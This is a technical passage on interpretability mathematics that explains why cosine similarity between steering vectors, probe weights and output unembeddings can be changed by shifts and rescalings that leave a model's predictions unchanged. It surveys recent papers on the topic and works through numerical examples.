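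As with the coding vectors, equal effects required different steering strengths. Zeng and colleagues tested each type of vector up to the strength at which its outputs broke down. For images, this range was 1.5 times as wide for text vectors as for image vectors in UniAR, and more than three times as wide in Emu3.5. Recovery therefore compares the effects that vectors can achieve within their usable ranges, and a text vector may need a much higher strength to match an image vector.

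A shared direction could explain the results for depth. If two vectors each have cosine *a* with the same direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is *a*². Two vectors with a cosine of 0.03 could therefore each have a cosine of about 0.17 with a common depth direction. A strong push could make that small component effective, as long as the rest of the vector did little damage.

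Alternatively, the vectors may have no relevant part in common, and later layers may turn different changes in the activations into the same output. Text and image activations lie far apart in UniAR. For depth, the average activation for images of nearby objects is seven times as far from the average for sentences about nearby objects as it is from the average for images of distant objects. If Zeng and colleagues removed from each vector its component along the other and steered again, the result would do little to separate the two explanations, because at a cosine of 0.03 the vectors would barely change. A better test would search for the smallest part of each vector that keeps its effect and compare those parts.

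One of their control experiments shows that much of a vector can be irrelevant to steering. They averaged text vectors with random directions of the same length and rescaled the result, which should leave a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. Across six concepts, the best rate at which a judge recognised the intended concept in steered text fell only from 0.76 to 0.72.

### Telling the causes apart

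Estimation noise can make two estimates of the same direction look different, as it did for the concept vectors from only eight stories. More data should raise the cosine between them, whereas the cosine between estimates of two different directions levels off below 1.

This check needs separate samples, because shared data raises the cosine. For each of 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors from increasingly large subsets of 500 activation pairs with the vector from all 500. A subset of 250 pairs supplies half the data behind the full vector. If the pairs were pure noise, these two vectors would still have a cosine of about √(250/500), or 0.71, while vectors from two separate halves would have a cosine near 0.

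Noise can't explain the low cosine between the text and image vectors for depth in UniAR. Vectors from random halves of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.91, so correcting for noise would leave the text-image cosine at about 0.03. Noise could matter more for emotion in Emu3.5, where image vectors from random halves were less similar. But even if their cosine was 0.45, the lowest reported for any vector, the correction would raise the text-image cosine only from 0.09 to about 0.14.

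If two probes differ only along directions in which the activations don't vary, their scores on that data correlate perfectly. A researcher can test whether the difference matters elsewhere by scoring texts from a new source with both probes and checking whether the correlation holds. The scores of two noisy probes usually correlate less well even on the original data, because noise also affects directions in which the activations vary.

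To test whether two steering vectors with low cosine do the same job, one can compare the changes they cause in later layers. If two perpendicular vectors added at layer 8 lead to parallel changes at layer 16, the layers in between have mapped different vectors to a similar result. This mapping can also vary with the input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) computed a difference vector for each test example and recorded the lowest steering strength that brought out the concept. Across pairs of examples, the cosine between difference vectors was almost uncorrelated with the gap between those strengths (correlation −0.034).

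### Perpendicular directions that interact

Perpendicular directions can also interact, so that changing the activations along one alters the effect of the other. Suppose a unit in a later layer switches on when the sum of two coordinates exceeds 1.5. Starting from (0, 0), adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the unit off, but adding both switches it on. The two vectors are perpendicular in the layer where the researcher adds them, but the unit responds to them in the same way because each raises the sum by 1.

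More generally, pushes u and v change the output scores by Ju and Jv. The inner product of these changes is

(Ju)ᵀ(Jv) = uᵀJᵀJv

The matrix JᵀJ plays the same role as the covariance in the Mahalanobis cosine. It gives more weight to directions that affect the output, so perpendicular vectors can have overlapping effects, and vectors with a high cosine can have separate ones. The formula covers only small pushes, so it misses interactions like the one in the example of the unit that switches on, which appears only when a push is large enough.

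*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for a reply's language and its conciseness are close to perpendicular, and that a researcher can add both without one cancelling the other. The paper suggests that this works because the vectors share no components. The near-zero cosine fits that explanation, but the vectors might also combine well because the model's later layers happen to handle language and length separately. Pairs with higher cosines would be a useful comparison, since they should interfere more if the paper's explanation is right.

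## Output labels: the same predictions at almost any cosine

The last layer of a language model holds one vector, called an unembedding, for each token the model can output. Researchers compare unembeddings by cosine, as they do concept directions. But the cosine between two unembeddings can provably move from −1 to 1 without changing any of the model's predictions.

### From scores to probabilities

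Let h be the final activation for some text and gᵢ the unembedding of label i. The model gives each label a score, h · gᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(h · gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · gⱼ)

Image classifiers that choose one label per image use the same formula.

If we add the same vector t to every unembedding, the score of label i becomes h · gᵢ + h · t. The extra term depends on the text but not on the label. It multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Here are three versions of a classifier with two labels, applied to the activation h = (2, 1):

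| Vector added to both labels | Label A | Label B | Cosine | Scores | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 73.1% |
| (10, 10) | (11, 10) | (10, 11) | 0.995 | 32 and 31 | 73.1% |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 73.1% |

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, which is 1 in every row. The three versions also give the same probabilities as each other for every other activation, although judging by cosine, A and B look unrelated in one version, nearly identical in another and opposite in the third.

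### Nielsen's theorem

Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that for any softmax classifier and any two labels with different unembeddings, there is another model that gives the same probabilities for all labels and inputs but has a cosine of 1 between the two unembeddings, and another with a cosine of −1.

The proof adds the same vector to every unembedding. Subtracting the midpoint of g₁ and g₂ makes the two labels point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Adding g₁ − 2g₂ instead turns them into 2(g₁ − g₂) and g₁ − g₂, which point the same way and have a cosine of 1. For example, if the labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding (1, −2) gives (2, −2) and (1, −1).

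Values in between are available as well. Suppose the two labels are on opposite sides of zero, each at distance r, and we move both by a distance s at right angles to the line joining them. Their cosine is then

(s² − r²) / (s² + r²)

which rises from −1 at s = 0, through 0 at s = r, towards 1.

One shift moves all the labels, so it can't set every cosine independently. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 8 billion pairs, while a shift has only as many adjustable numbers as the activation has dimensions. We can choose a shift that gives one pair the cosine we want, but that shift also determines the cosines of all the other pairs.

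In "tied" models, one matrix supplies both the unembeddings and the vectors that represent tokens at the input, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains. Shifting the unembeddings would therefore change what the first layer receives. The equivalent model in Nielsen's theorem still exists, but it needs separate input and output matrices.

### Centring and equal lengths

Centring the unembeddings, by subtracting their average from each one, removes the freedom to shift them. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) assumes centred unembeddings, which loses no generality because centring doesn't change any probabilities. Nielsen agrees that centring removes the ambiguity, but finds that the cosine still doesn't show whether two labels are probable for the same inputs.

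The directions from the constructed example show this. If three labels have directions (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−6, 0), which average to zero, the first two have a cosine of 0.8. On the activation (0, 5) the scores are 5, −5 and 0, so the first label has a probability of 99.3 percent and the second less than 0.01 percent. If the directions are instead (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2), which also average to zero, the first two have a cosine of −0.8, but on the same activation each has a probability of almost exactly 50 percent.

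Giving all the unembeddings the same length doesn't make cosine a reliable guide to which labels the model will confuse. The unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) are centred and have length 1. The first two are perpendicular, yet their labels share nearly all the probability on the activation (5, 5). Two unembeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 differ by a vector of length 0.63, and an activation of length 10 along that difference makes one label about 560 times as probable as the other.

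In each case, the relative probability of two labels depends on the difference between their unembeddings:

log(p(i) / p(j)) = h · (gᵢ − gⱼ)

### Rankings and label combinations

Nielsen and Grivas (2026) use these differences in their ICML workshop paper, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*. Label i ranks above label j whenever h · (gᵢ − gⱼ) is positive, so the possible rankings depend on the directions of the differences. The cosines between all pairs of differences are enough to determine which rankings a model can produce, but the cosines between the unembeddings are not.

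With three labels, the same cosines can produce different predictions. Suppose A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), and C is either (1, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). Both choices of C give the same cosines among the labels. With C at (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) gives C the highest score. With C at (0.5, 0.5), C's score is always the average of the scores for A and B, so it can never exceed both. The cosine between the differences C − A and C − B is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second, where any activation that gives C a higher score than A also gives it a lower score than B.

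*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) found that 13 of 150 public models had output tokens that could not rank first for any input. These tokens were very infrequent and unlikely to affect the models' quality.

Computing all the cosines between differences is easy for a few emotion labels, but for 128,000 tokens there would be more than 10¹⁹ of them. They would also show only which rankings are possible, not how often ordinary text produces each one.

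Cosines between the labels themselves are more informative when a classifier accepts or rejects each label separately. Such a classifier applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−h · gᵢ)), to each score h · gᵢ and accepts the label if the score is positive. Adding the same vector to every label can now change the classifier's decisions. On the activation (2, −1), the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 2 and −1, so the classifier accepts only the first. After we add (10, 10) to both labels, they score 12 and 9, and it accepts both.

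Nielsen and Grivas show that the pairwise cosines determine which combinations of labels such a classifier can give. Two labels always receive the same decision at a cosine of 1 and opposite decisions at −1. At any value in between, all four combinations are possible, but the cosine affects the share of activation directions that produces each one. The two decisions differ on half of all activation directions at a cosine of 0 and on about 20 percent at 0.8.

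With more labels, some combinations become impossible. Three label vectors of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have pairwise cosines of −0.5 and add up to zero. Their scores also add up to zero, so the classifier can never accept all three. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* finds exponentially many combinations that no input can produce in classifiers with thousands of labels and fewer input features than labels.

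### Rescaled embeddings

Stretching the space can change cosines as freely as shifting it. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed linear recommender models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from the inner product. In matrix form, the model approximates a table X of users and items by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, we can replace

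A with AD, and B with BD⁻¹

The product stays the same, because D and D⁻¹ cancel, but the cosine between items i and j becomes

cos_D(bᵢ, bⱼ) = bᵢᵀD⁻²bⱼ / (√(bᵢᵀD⁻²bᵢ) × √(bⱼᵀD⁻²bⱼ))

Suppose two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and a user at (2, 1) gives them scores of 3 and 1. Multiplying the items' first coordinates by 3 moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and raises their cosine to 0.8. If we also divide the user's first coordinate by 3, the scores are still 3 and 1.

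This freedom depends on the penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small. If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, every D is equally good. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D makes all the item vectors perpendicular to each other. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, as weight decay does in deep learning, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

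They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that belonged to five clusters. Three rescalings of one trained model, none of them extreme, gave very different patterns of cosines between the same items.

A softmax classifier allows the same rescaling if its activations shrink in the directions where its unembeddings stretch. This also changes the cosines between the differences of unembeddings. Nielsen and Grivas's result still holds, because the stretched differences allow the same rankings. The cosines determine which rankings are possible, but many sets of cosines allow the same rankings.

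### Training on unit-length vectors

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this algebra but blames the training objective instead of the cosine. It argues that the freedom to rescale never arises if training forces every item vector to have length 1, because a rescaled solution would violate that constraint. Contrastive models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, already normalise their vectors during training.

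The argument fully covers shifts, although Bouhsine doesn't discuss them. The distance between two vectors of length 1 determines their cosine, and shifting both vectors equally doesn't change that distance. If the shifted vectors still have length 1, their cosine is also unchanged.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap for rescaling because it omits the case where stretching one coordinate and shrinking another keeps a vector's length the same. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 leaves both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5.

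Each additional item adds one equation that the stretch factors must satisfy, so in k dimensions, k items in sufficiently varied directions rule out every diagonal rescaling. But the product also stays the same under any other invertible matrix, including ones that mix coordinates. Ruling out all of those except rotations takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items, which is 1,275 in 50 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 8.4 million, far more than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, so fixing only the lengths of the unembeddings would leave many equivalent models with different cosines. Fixing the lengths of the activations too, as CLIP does with its images and captions, adds an equation for every input and can remove the remaining freedom.

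The reply offers little reassurance about concept directions. Researchers compute them after training, and Bouhsine concedes that normalising vectors then can't undo distortions from training, although the paper's abstract suggests it can. Bouhsine also concedes that in deep networks, dropout, weight decay and similar techniques implicitly set a scaling for each layer. Even a unique cosine isn't necessarily useful, since the perpendicular labels that shared their probability on (5, 5) already had length 1. PulseAugur, an aggregator with machine-written summaries, lists the paper as withdrawn by its author and gives no reason.

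### The causal inner product

Another approach is to leave training alone and choose a better inner product afterwards. Park and colleagues propose a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. They call such concepts causally separable and the resulting measure the causal inner product. In the form that Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, use, it is

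⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the unembeddings g, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

The inverse gives less weight to coordinates in which unembeddings are large. If Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a causal inner product of 9/9 − 1/1 = 0. They are perpendicular in this geometry, although their ordinary cosine is 0.8.

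Stretching the unembeddings also changes Σ, and the two changes cancel exactly except for the small identity term, so the causal inner product between two differences of unembeddings doesn't depend on the rescaling. Shifting the unembeddings still affects it, because Σ in this form is not centred. Subtracting the average unembedding before computing Σ would fix that.

Acharya and colleagues tested whether this geometry helps transfer concepts between languages. They computed directions for 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, from the final-layer activations of 17 models. To move a direction from one language to another, they rescaled it with the first language's Σ⁻¹ᐟ², rotated it to match the second language, and reversed the rescaling with the second language's Σ. They then computed the cosine between the transferred direction and the one computed in the second language.

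Across four language pairs, this method beat a plain rotation in 50.3 percent of comparisons, with an average gain in cosine of 0.0009. A control that kept the amounts of stretching in Σ but randomised the directions beat the rotation in 51.0 percent, with an average gain of 0.0010. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.95), so the particular directions in Σ brought no measurable benefit.

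The test doesn't directly contradict the claim that separable concepts are perpendicular in this geometry, and it may have used the inverse of the correct weighting. When we stretched the items in the recommender example, we had to shrink the users, and a language model's activations correspond to the users. An inner product that rescaling doesn't change must therefore weight activation directions by Σ, but the test used the inverse of Σ on directions computed from activations. Repeating the test with Σ would show whether this matters.

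Acharya and colleagues found that activation directions and unembedding differences for concepts lie in different parts of the space. They ordered the directions in Σ from largest variance to smallest. On average, the directions needed to cover half of an activation vector's squared length held 93 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for a random vector, so activation vectors leaned towards the low-variance directions. In the four models where they compared unembedding differences for concepts with those for random token pairs, the concept differences leaned towards the high-variance directions. The cosine between two concepts' unembedding differences is therefore a poor substitute for the cosine between their activation directions.

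### Directions in middle layers

Nielsen's theorem doesn't apply directly to concept directions in middle layers, because the model doesn't use them as labels in a softmax. A common shift also doesn't affect directions computed as differences in means, because the subtraction cancels it.

The theorem does apply to a probe at any layer that uses a softmax to choose among several concepts. Its weight vectors are unembeddings for a small set of labels, so we can add the same vector to all of them without changing any classification. The usual penalty on large weights selects the centred version, so with two concepts the cosine is −1, as it was for two centred class means. Separate probes with their own thresholds resemble the sigmoid case, and shifting their weights would change their decisions.

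Rescaling applies only partly here. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, stretched the activations just before the final linear layer of two small image classifiers and adjusted that layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average in a digit-recognition network and by 0.05 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With a stronger stretch, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37 percent of the photographs.

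Cain did not test transformers, and notes that residual connections and normalisation may restrict the freedom. The Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models in Acharya and colleagues' study divide the residual stream by its size before passing it to each block. Stretching one coordinate changes that size by a different amount for each text, so no fixed adjustment to the later weights can compensate exactly. Rotations preserve the size but also leave every cosine unchanged. The cosine between two directions in the residual stream is therefore much less arbitrary than the cosine between two labels.

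Other parts of the same models also have this freedom. Inside a standard attention head, one matrix produces the values that the head moves between tokens, and another writes the result back to the residual stream. We can stretch the values and adjust the second matrix without changing the output, so cosines between concept directions inside a head depend on an arbitrary scaling. The same is true after the final normalisation, where the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor just before applying the unembeddings.

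The causal inner product doesn't automatically carry over to middle layers either, because Σ describes the unembeddings, while directions in middle layers act through all the layers that follow. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from the principle that a transformation that preserves the model's predictions should not change a similarity measure. The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes meets this standard for rescaling at any layer, because it is the correlation between their scores, which stay the same when the probe weights compensate for the rescaling. The inner product of the changes that two steering vectors cause in the output also meets it.
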